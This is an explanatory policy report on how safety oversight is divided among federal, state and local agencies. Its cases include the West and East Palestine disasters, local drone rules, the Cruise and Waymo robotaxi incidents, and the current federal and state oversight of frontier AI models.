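**A memorandum of understanding** is a written agreement about who does what. Freeman and Rossi think it may be the most common tool because agencies can sign one quickly and change it later. In 1954, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that only one of them would normally act against a company over a given prescription drug advertisement. But courts generally cannot enforce these agreements, no central database contains them, and an agency that loses interest can stop cooperating. They suit agencies that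 already want to work together and mostly need to settle the details.

An agreement can also spread a mistaken assumption. The Army battalion's agreement with the airport's control tower required Army pilots to keep to the published altitudes on the helicopter routes. This made it more natural for the pilots to assume that those altitudes kept them away from airplanes. Anyone who signs such an agreement should ask what each rule in it is meant to prevent.

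A **joint rule** is a regulation that two or more agencies write together. In 2009 carmakers faced the prospect of separate standards from NHTSA for fuel economy, from the EPA for greenhouse gases, and from California. The two federal agencies reconciled their cost models and issued a joint rule in 2010, and California agreed to accept compliance with it. A joint rule binds companies, and the public can comment on it and challenge it in court. Writing one takes a lot of work, which may be why only about 4 percent of federal rules in 2010 were joint. The approach fails when the agencies' statutes require different things or neither agency will compromise. Agencies can also change course, as the same two did in 2020 when they issued another joint rule that weakened later standards.

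A less obvious drawback of joint rules is that two agencies that adopt the same model also adopt its mistakes, so they make the same errors rather than independent ones. Freeman and Rossi argue that close coordination lets agencies monitor each other better. It probably helps them monitor each other's effort more than each other's judgment. The best compromise is for agencies to share data, definitions and reporting forms, but to do their analysis separately wherever one agency is meant to catch the other's errors.

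All four tools are weak when agencies seriously disagree, and someone above the agencies then has to decide. The White House can sometimes do this. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a council of financial regulators, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, partly to settle such disputes. Whoever designs the oversight system should name in advance the person who will decide.

### How to find gaps before an accident

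It is better to describe agencies' responsibilities by starting from the hazard than by listing the laws each agency administers, as agencies tend to do. A list of laws would not have revealed the danger in West, because every agency there could point to a law it was carrying out.

1. **List the ways people could get hurt.** Include ordinary ones such as fire, and ask operators, emergency crews and inspectors as well as lawyers. For the warehouse in West, the list would include "ammonium nitrate explodes in a fire" as a separate entry from "ammonia leaks."
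2. **Name a responsible body for each of the eight oversight functions.** Do this for every hazard on the list, and write down the legal power that the body would use. "Several agencies" is not an acceptable answer. If two bodies share a function, record which one acts first.
3. **Ask each body to confirm its entries in writing.** It should also state what it does not cover. A body that says "we only collect the reports" has identified a gap.
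4. **Check the exemptions and cutoffs.** Look for missing chemicals, old equipment, military users and anything just below a threshold, whether the law measures pounds of fertilizer or, as some AI laws do, the computation used to train a model.
5. **Find out whether anyone uses the power.** Ask for the date of the last inspection and the number of inspectors. OSHA's authority over the warehouse meant little after 28 years without a visit.
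6. **Write down what each safeguard assumes about the others.** Then ask the people responsible for those other safeguards whether the assumption is true. One question to the FAA about the purpose of the altitude limits would have corrected the Army pilots' mistake.
7. **Combine the near-miss reports.** Agree on one measurable definition of a near miss, count the cases across all agencies, and tell everyone who was involved in each one.
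8. **Rehearse an accident.** Put the agencies in a room, describe a disaster, and ask who could have prevented it a month earlier. If everyone looks at someone else, return to the second step.
9. **Give one official the list of gaps and a deadline for each.** That official should publish the open ones, unless doing so would help an attacker, and explain any decision to leave one open.

A small team could probably do the first draft for one technology in a few months. It should repeat the work whenever the technology changes substantially, and at least every two or three years, because companies introduce new products faster than legislatures revise lists.

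The first eight steps would very likely have exposed the problem in West, since the state already had the company's report of up to 270 tons. They would have helped less near Reagan National, where controllers had found the danger and proposed a solution more than a decade before the collision. The ninth step would have mattered most there, because an FAA official who had to publish the controllers' proposal and sign a reason for rejecting it would have found it much harder to leave the route where it was.

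## What local bodies do, and what they need to do it

Most of the people killed in the West explosion were emergency responders. Local crews face a hazard no matter how other agencies divide responsibility for it, and they often know less about it than anyone else involved. Cities and counties also have powers that can make accidents rarer or less deadly.

### The local jobs

At a serious accident, an incident commander, usually a senior fire officer, takes charge of the scene. State and federal specialists who arrive later normally advise the commander. State law determines who can order an evacuation, often a mayor, a sheriff or the governor, but that official relies on the commander's view of how far the danger extends. A bigger evacuation zone is not always safer, because moving hospital and nursing-home patients can kill some of them.

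Fire and building codes work more slowly. Most cities, or their states, adopt and amend model codes written by private organizations such as the International Code Council. Local inspectors then check that a warehouse has working sprinklers and keeps incompatible chemicals apart.

Zoning may be the most valuable local power over industrial hazards, because it can keep houses away from a chemical plant. It is also easy to misuse, because a town that allows houses near the plant collects property tax on them every year, while an accident may never happen. Mistakes last because new zoning rules generally don't apply to existing buildings.

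Local police enforce traffic law. Where a state has designated routes for trucks with hazardous cargo, they can also keep those trucks on them.

Local bodies rarely regulate the design of products, mainly because they are too small. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars a year, so a town of 5,000 people accounts for about 240. A carmaker would stop selling there rather than redesign its brakes, and residents would buy their cars in the next town. The town also could not afford to test brakes, and state or federal law may forbid it to regulate them.

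Cities can rely on standards that others have written. A building code can require electrical equipment to be tested by a recognized laboratory, so the city doesn't have to write a test itself. In 2023 New York City went further and banned the sale of e-bikes and e-bike batteries that did not meet existing private safety standards. But New York has more than eight million people, and few other cities could expect manufacturers to respond to such a rule.

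### What a chemical plant must report

In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year, a leak from a West Virginia plant with the same owner sent more than 100 people for medical treatment. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires companies to tell local officials what chemicals they have.

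| Report | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning notice | The site holds an "extremely hazardous substance" above a set amount | State commission and local committee |
| Yearly inventory, due March 1 | Hazardous chemicals on site, with amounts and locations | State commission, local committee and local fire department |
| Release notice, immediately and then in writing | What escaped, how much, and the health risks | State commission and local committee; for many chemicals, also the National Response Center |
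| Yearly toxics report, due July 1 | Routine releases of listed toxic chemicals | EPA and the state |

For most hazardous chemicals, the inventory requirement starts at 10,000 pounds. For extremely hazardous substances it starts at 500 pounds or less.

Each governor appoints a state commission, which divides the state into planning districts, appoints a committee for each and reviews the committees' plans. According to the EPA's *Local Emergency Planning Committees*, each committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health and hospital officials, community groups, the media and representatives of the facilities. Most members are volunteers. The committee uses the reports to write an emergency plan, including evacuation routes and whom to call at each plant. It reviews the plan at least once a year, and must give residents information about local chemicals if they ask. The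 fire department can inspect a site that files an inventory.

The reports go directly to the people who would respond, and the fire department gets its own copy even if the committee has stopped meeting. The planning duty is narrower than the reporting duty, because committees only have to plan for extremely hazardous substances, which about one in six reporting facilities hold. The ammonium nitrate in West, Texas, was not listed as one.

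The EPA can fine companies that fail to report, but it has little power to make a committee plan. Congress wrote the law before the Supreme Court developed the modern anti-commandeering rule, and a court today probably would not force an unwilling governor to appoint a commission. Congress also provided no regular operating money.

### How well the committees work

The most recent national figures come from the EPA's *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions*, published in April 2023. The EPA questioned the state commissions in October 2021, and all 50 states and two territories replied, though some skipped questions. They reported 2,554 active committees, 635 inactive ones and 601 whose status was unknown, so between 17 and 33 percent were not working, depending on how many of the unknown ones were inactive. In 1994 the share was about a fifth, with rural and thinly populated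 counties doing worst, so there is no sign of much improvement since. The total number of committees has also fallen from more than 4,000, partly because of mergers, which may be a sensible response to a shortage of volunteers.

Some 327 committees had no emergency plan, and the status of plans at another 451 was unknown, which together make up about a fifth of the total. Nearly half the committees had written or helped to write an "all-hazards" plan, which is supposed to cover chemicals along with floods and storms. About 23 states had no operating budget for this work, and 21 said a lack of money kept them from helping committees write or rehearse their plans.

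Earlier results look more encouraging, but they leave out inactive committees, which are the main problem. In the EPA's *1999 Nationwide LEPC Survey*, active committees had 23 members on average, and more than three-quarters had submitted finished plans to their state. Counts of plans and meetings are also weak evidence that anyone could carry out the plan at two in the morning. An unannounced exercise would be a better test.

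The EPA does not receive the yearly inventories, so it could not determine whether places with inactive committees contain dangerous chemicals. Each state commission receives the inventories and should know which of its committees are active. A state could compare the two lists at little cost, then spend its limited money on districts with large stores of chemicals and no working committee.

### The decision in East Palestine

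The 1986 law mostly exempts chemicals in transit, so even an excellent committee's inventories would not have shown what Norfolk Southern's train 32N was carrying. On the evening of February 3, 2023, an overheated wheel bearing on the train failed and 38 cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, a town of fewer than 5,000 people. Three tank cars of flammable and combustible liquids broke open, and fire spread through the wreckage. Responders evacuated about 2,000 residents from a one-mile zone.

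Five other tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make plastic. The derailment did not break them open, but fire heated four of them, and their safety valves released material until the afternoon of February 4. The railroad and its contractors then told the incident commander, the local fire chief, that a chemical reaction was under way inside one car and that the car could burst. They feared polymerization, in which the molecules link together and give off heat.

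The chief had about 13 minutes to decide. He expanded the evacuation zone and approved a "vent and burn," in which a contractor breaches a tank car and burns off its contents. On the afternoon of February 6, the contractor did this to all five cars, sending a column of black smoke over the town.

The NTSB concluded that the vent and burn was unnecessary. The railroad and its contractors had wrongly said the cars were at risk of catastrophic failure, which created "unwarranted urgency." The company that shipped the vinyl chloride had told them it disagreed, but nobody told the chief. The NTSB's announcement of its findings, *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), described the information behind his decision as "incomplete and misleading."

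The board identified two other problems that had exposed responders and residents to more danger. Norfolk Southern was slow to send responders the list of what the train was carrying, and Ohio required too little training for volunteer firefighters.

The small-town fire chief's authority to make the decision was less of a problem than his reliance on a single source, the railroad responsible for the train. A governor or federal official who heard only the railroad's account would probably have made the same choice, and might have made it later. A ten-minute call with the shipper's chemists might have changed the outcome.

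The delay in sending the cargo list was easier to fix. In June 2024, PHMSA adopted a rule requiring railroads to keep the list electronically and send it promptly to local responders after an accident. But the rule does not ensure that a commander hears from experts who disagree with the railroad.

### Drones over Newton

Drones raise the opposite problem, of a city trying to do too much. In December 2016, Newton, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance on drones weighing less than 55 pounds, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Michael Singer, a doctor and certified drone pilot who lived there, challenged four of its provisions:

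- Owners had to register their drones with the city.
- Nobody could fly below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission.
- Nobody could fly over city property at any height without the city's permission.
- Operators had to keep their drones in sight.

In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young struck down all four provisions. Federal rules generally kept drones below 400 feet, so the second and third provisions together banned flying in Newton without permission from the owner of the land below. Congress had told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace, so a city could not keep them out. The FAA had also reserved registration for itself. Newton's rule on keeping drones in sight resembled the federal one, but the federal rule allowed a designated observer to watch the drone in some circumstances and let operators apply for a waiver.

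This was the first time a federal court had struck down a local drone ordinance, according to Holland & Knight's *Local Drone Law Struck Down by Federal Preemption* (2017). Newton later dropped its appeal, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Judge Young rejected Singer's broader argument that federal law left no room for local drone rules. The parts of the ordinance that Singer had not challenged survived, including a ban on using drones for surveillance where people reasonably expect privacy.

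The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023) sets stricter limits on states and cities than the judge did. It says they may not regulate flight safety or the efficient use of airspace at any altitude, even by copying a federal rule and enforcing it themselves. It also says they may not license drone pilots, set safety requirements for manufacturing drones, or require geo-fencing, software that keeps a drone out of certain areas. This is the agency's view of its own authority, and a court could disagree.

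The FAA accepts that cities can still decide where drones take off and land and where an operator may stand, and can apply ordinary laws on voyeurism, trespass and reckless endangerment. A privacy rule would probably survive a legal challenge if it covered only low flights over a school or park, but not if it covered the whole city. Newton could have protected much of its residents' privacy by punishing what people did with drones instead of restricting where drones could fly.

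Enforcement requires both federal and local agencies. Federal law does not let the FAA delegate formal enforcement to local police, but police officers are far more likely than FAA inspectors to find the person flying a drone. The FAA therefore runs a Law Enforcement Assistance Program, whose agents advise police departments, and publishes a guide to distinguishing lawful from unlawful flights. Police can gather evidence for a federal case and bring their own charges under state law. According to Autonomy Global's *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline*, since December 2025 they can also obtain authority to use approved equipment against threatening drones, a power that Congress had previously limited to a few federal bodies.

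Control of take-off sites may soon matter less. Most commercial drones now need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*), and the FAA has proposed making such flights routine. The final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Once drones can fly for miles, a city that refuses a delivery hub may still get flights from a hub in the next town. The city will then have to take complaints about noise or near misses to the FAA.

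### Conditions for a useful local role

A local body needs information before an accident, in a form that a crew can read on the way to the site. One page is enough for the first few minutes if it covers what is on the site, where it is, how to shut it off and how far back to stay. A regulator could require the operator to deliver that page before starting operations. The page should go to the fire department as well as to any planning committee, since the committee may be inactive.

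The page should also name someone who understands the technology, can be reached at night and does not work for the operator. The commander needs the operator's experts too, because they will often know the most. The response in East Palestine lacked a rule requiring the operator to tell the commander when a qualified expert disagrees with its advice, and to put that expert on the phone.

Training costs money every year because volunteers leave and their replacements must be trained from the beginning. PHMSA's grants for hazardous-materials training are a good model, since the money comes from fees on companies that ship and carry dangerous goods. A state with no budget for its commission could similarly charge fees to the facilities that file inventories. Small towns do not each need a chemical response team if a county or group of counties can share one that arrives in time.

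Finally, local crews need a way to report problems to someone who can fix them. When robotaxis got in the way of San Francisco's fire engines, the fire department could record each incident but not change the software. Such reports should go to the agency that regulates the product, with a copy to the state, and the agency should have to reply publicly by a deadline. Without that requirement, the agency could dismiss a fire chief's report with little explanation, as the FAA did for years with the controllers' proposals at Reagan National.

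## Automated vehicles: a technology that crossed the old division

A car's brakes must meet a federal standard, and state law requires a human driver to stop behind a stopped school bus. In a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, the manufacturer's software both controls the brakes and determines whether the car stops for the bus. A federal rule for that software would therefore work much like a traffic law, and a state driving test for it would be much like a vehicle performance standard.

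In February 2016 NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, told Google that it would treat the self-driving software, rather than anyone sitting in the car, as the "driver" under several federal standards. This was a sensible way to read rules that assume a person is behind the wheel, but licensing drivers is the states' job. Since then NHTSA has regulated the software as vehicle equipment, while the states have decided whether the cars may use their roads.

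### Federal guidance without a federal standard

NHTSA's first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016, asked developers to submit a 15-point safety assessment and asked states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government. It also raised the idea of requiring federal approval before sale. A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced it with shorter guidance that covered 12 topics and did not ask developers to submit anything. Developers could ignore the new guidance, and NHTSA urged states not to make it binding by writing its contents into law.

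Congress came close to acting in 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, and required developers to certify how they were addressing safety. It would also have let each manufacturer exempt as many as 100,000 vehicles a year from federal standards, up from 2,500. A similar Senate bill cleared its committee but never reached a vote. Some senators objected that it would displace state rules before any federal ones existed, and trial lawyers wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into arbitration.

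In June 2021 NHTSA used its existing authority to order companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. For a serious crash, the first report was due within one day and an update within ten. Since June 2025 companies have had five days for the first report, and they no longer have to report a crash that causes only minor property damage. When a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the agency the same day and filed its required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The longer deadline gives a company time to get its facts right, but a dangerous fault could recur before the report arrives. Waymo's cars were already driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, or about 1.4 million miles in five days.

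As of late 2026, Congress has not passed a general law on automated vehicles. A new House bill, also called the SELF DRIVE Act, would require developers to have a "safety case," a structured, evidence-based argument that their system is safe. It would again limit state rules. NHTSA is adapting older standards to vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* commits the department to putting safety first while removing unnecessary regulation.

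The federal government still has no standard for how well the software must drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials are working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements would extend federal regulation to matters that state traffic law has always covered.

### California's two permits

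A company that wants to run a robotaxi service in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and regular use. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

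Cities issue neither permit. By August 2023 San Francisco's fire department had recorded about 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. The city asked the commission to hold back the two companies that ran them, Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google. On August 10 the commission voted three to one to let both charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The DMV still had the power to act, and when a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on an emergency call a week later, it asked Cruise to cut its fleet in half. Cruise agreed.

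San Francisco has more control over robotaxis at its airport than on its streets, because the city owns the airport. When Waymo wanted to pick up passengers there, the airport could require it to start with a specialist in the driver's seat and move to driverless trips in stages. On ordinary streets, the city is mostly limited to complaining. A 2024 state bill that would have given cities some control over robotaxis failed. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city took its complaints there in July 2026, after robotaxis had disrupted traffic on July 4 and malfunctioned in a power outage.

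### What Cruise told each agency

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024). The robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and causing severe injuries.

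More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Employees planned to play officials a 45-second video and answer any questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself." They did not mention the dragging to NHTSA or the DMV, and a poor internet connection probably kept both agencies from seeing it.

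| Agency | What it saw on October 3 | When it learned the rest | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transportation agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | The same day | Investigate the crash and report problems, but not suspend a permit |
| NHTSA | A video that froze or stopped before the dragging | That afternoon, when Cruise sent the full video | Investigate, seek a recall, impose civil penalties |
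| California DMV | Disputed; the DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | From another agency; Cruise sent the full video on October 13 | Suspend the permits to drive |
| Utilities commission | No video; Cruise employees say it declined to watch | Cruise answered its request for data on October 19 | Suspend the passenger permits, impose fines |

The law firm did not interview any regulators, so most of this account comes from Cruise's employees and records. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm also represented GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report is more convincing where it embarrasses Cruise. One employee agreed with the DMV that Cruise had not shown it the full video. Another told the firm they had heard that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet."

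On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld information. The utilities commission suspended Cruise's passenger permits the same day. These orders applied only in California, but Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars in other states two days later. NHTSA had opened an inquiry on October 16, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

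The financial penalties came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was part of an agreement in which Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The agreement put off prosecution for three years, on condition that Cruise adopt a safety compliance program and report on it annually. The injured woman reportedly settled with Cruise for between $8 million and $12 million. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The strongest pressure on Cruise therefore came from the suspended state permits and her claim for damages.

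### How the DMV found out

The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, which it did not name. NHTSA and three city agencies had the information on October 3. Someone had probably told the DMV by October 10, because that day it asked Cruise for video that continued well past the first impact. The overlap in oversight was useful because several agencies were collecting information about the same crash. If Cruise had needed to brief only the DMV, the dragging might have stayed hidden for much longer.

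The overlap also made up for a gap in the state's reporting rules. The DMV had a form for reporting collisions, but Cruise concluded that it applied only to cars with testing permits, and the robotaxi in this crash was operating under a permit for regular use. Under that interpretation, a company had to tell the DMV less about its crashes once it was serving the public.

NHTSA's reporting order helped in a different way, by requiring Cruise to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise had left the first two reports largely to a paralegal, and both omitted the dragging, which he said he did not know about when he wrote the first one. Prosecutors could charge Cruise over the first report, a document they would not have had if the company had only held a video meeting.

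Still, the DMV was fortunate that someone told it. NHTSA had the full video three weeks before the suspension. The state and federal governments should not leave this to chance. They could, at very little cost, require a company to send the same crash report and video to every agency that can restrict its cars.

### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. A news report prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) said that similar incidents were likely, given how many miles the cars drove, but listed only this one.

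The school district in Austin, Texas, soon found many more. The news from Atlanta led it to review footage from its bus cameras, which record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. On November 20 the district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

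In the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD said that five of the violations happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates would solve the problem. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children ride the buses, but Waymo declined.

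The district could not force Waymo to stop, because Texas law bars local bodies from regulating automated vehicles. It could issue $300 tickets, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Tickets for all 19 violations would have cost Waymo $5,700.

The letter was more effective once it reached Washington. Four days after the district sent it, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause operations during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 10 Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. In practice, the recall added to the federal record an update that Waymo had already installed.

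Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of school buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to an August update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

The faulty update was probably not the only cause of the violations. FOX 7 reported violations going back to the first week of classes in August, but Waymo says most cars did not get the update until mid-September. More violations followed the recall. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

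On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus because of a human error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what happened. The car stopped and sent a query to one of the company's remote agents, who help when the software is unsure, about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Neither a federal software standard nor a state driving test for the car would necessarily have prevented this. Regulators also need to cover the people who advise the cars, including those who work in another state.

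Five other vehicles passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's cameras recorded thousands of violations that school year, and that officials said the vast majority involved human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The total number of violations cannot show whether he is right, because human drivers encounter far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. Even if Waymo's cars do better on average, a fault in their software can affect the whole fleet until the company corrects it.

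The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and made the school district a party alongside Waymo, so the district, which had found the violations, could help investigators. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the board later added an incident on March 25. The board cannot order Waymo to change anything, but it can investigate more than software defects, including how the company trains its remote agents.

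In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, Bot Mutiny reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars have improved. None of these incidents is known to have involved a collision or injury.

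The district's cameras and NHTSA's recall power worked well together. NHTSA responded to the letter quickly but was much slower to check the result. Almost a year passed between the end of the software update and the new inquiry, and in that time no agency restricted Waymo's cars around school buses. A 2025 Texas law let the state's motor-vehicle department authorize and suspend driverless services, but the authorization requirement took effect only in 2026.

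### California's rules on tickets and emergencies

Until July 2026, California police who saw a driverless car break a traffic law generally had nobody to ticket, because the state had written its moving-violation rules for human drivers. In 2025, police in one city stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and had to let it go.

Under a 2024 state law and new DMV rules, an officer can now send the manufacturer a notice that its car broke the law, and the manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can look for patterns in the notices and then restrict how many cars a company operates and how fast, where and in what weather they drive. This suits software better than a traffic ticket does, because a limit on the fleet gives the company a strong reason to fix the fault. A $300 fine may make one person drive more carefully, but it means little to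 a company with thousands of cars.

The new rules also address some of the fire department's complaints. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. If an emergency official sends a company an electronic message marking off an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. San Francisco still cannot control how many robotaxis use its streets.

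In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco, introduced a federal bill to create standard procedures for robotaxis that encounter emergency crews, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). San Francisco's leaders supported it, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026). This is a good subject for a national rule because a fire crew in a small town is unlikely to negotiate its own procedure with each company, and the companies would benefit from having only one to learn.

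### The argument over one national rule

The industry wants a single national rule mainly because each company writes one driving system for the whole country. If California required one following distance and Nevada another, a company would have to build and test both, and a truck would have to switch between them at the border. The issue has already arisen for trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing into regular use.

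Supporters also argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads, mostly in crashes involving human error. If automated cars crash less often, a state that keeps them out may have more deaths as a result. In the opinion piece *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) blames lawyers who profit from crashes for holding the technology back. Both the lawyers and the companies that would face fewer lawsuits have an interest in the outcome.

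States and cities answer that there is no federal driving standard to replace their rules. If Congress displaced those rules now, the public would rely mostly on voluntary guidance, crash reports, and recalls after something had gone wrong. State and local officials also tend to see problems first, and their fire crews and schoolchildren bear the consequences.

The industry is right about design, because a state has little reason to require its own sensors or braking software, and fifty versions could introduce new faults. Its case is much weaker on permission to operate. California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road about three weeks after the crash, when NHTSA's inquiry had just begun. A federal agency could have a similar power, but Congress would have to create it and pay for enough staff to use it. However, both of California's agencies had approved Cruise's service, and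 their permits did not prevent the crash, so the episode supports state power to suspend a fleet more than elaborate approval beforehand.

A sensible federal law would therefore set a national standard for how well the software must drive, and bar states from adding their own design requirements. States would keep the power to enforce traffic law, suspend a fleet and hear injury claims, and local emergency officials would keep the power to clear an area.

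Congress would need to spell out those exceptions because it wrote the existing car-safety statute, including its limit on state performance standards, for cars with human drivers. If NHTSA issued a standard for how software must respond to a stopped school bus, a company could argue that Texas's school-bus law was a different standard for the same aspect of performance, and that it no longer applied to cars without a human driver.

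## Who oversees frontier AI at present

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no binding federal safety standard either. As of early December 2026, federal oversight of them consists mainly of a small testing office, executive orders and a voluntary accord. California has a frontier safety law in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

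| Function | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Voluntary guidelines | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them |
| Approving products | Voluntary reviews | No role |
| Inspecting | Tests of models that developers agree to share | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Enforcing | No penalties specific to frontier safety | Attorneys general can seek fines |
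| Receiving incident reports | No mandatory reports under a frontier safety law | California's emergency services office; agencies in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Investigating accidents | No dedicated body | No dedicated body |
| Responding to emergencies | General law enforcement and cybersecurity agencies | State emergency agencies and local services |
| Compensating victims | No dedicated fund | Courts and liability law |

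### The federal testing office and the executive orders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also writes voluntary guidelines. CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so it depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

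CAISI has no founding statute, so a Commerce Secretary could reorganize or close it, much as the Interior Secretary merged the offshore drilling bureaus. Its budget is also small. *Frequently Asked Questions*, which Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote for a June 2026 draft bill, puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million, about what the Chemical Safety Board costs.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order does not itself preempt any state law, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do that. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is unconstitutional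 or conflicts with existing federal law.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers decisions such as hiring and lending rather than catastrophic accidents. California's frontier AI law remains in force, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how the state implements it will matter well beyond California.

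A June 2026 order on AI security provides for voluntary federal reviews of advanced models. In August the administration invited developers to review its safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, describes a bill requiring approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach." If that is right, the government already has some influence over releases, but without a statute specifying what a model must pass or how a company can appeal.

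On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and a White House task force set them for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company is to hire an external safety auditor by December 31. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

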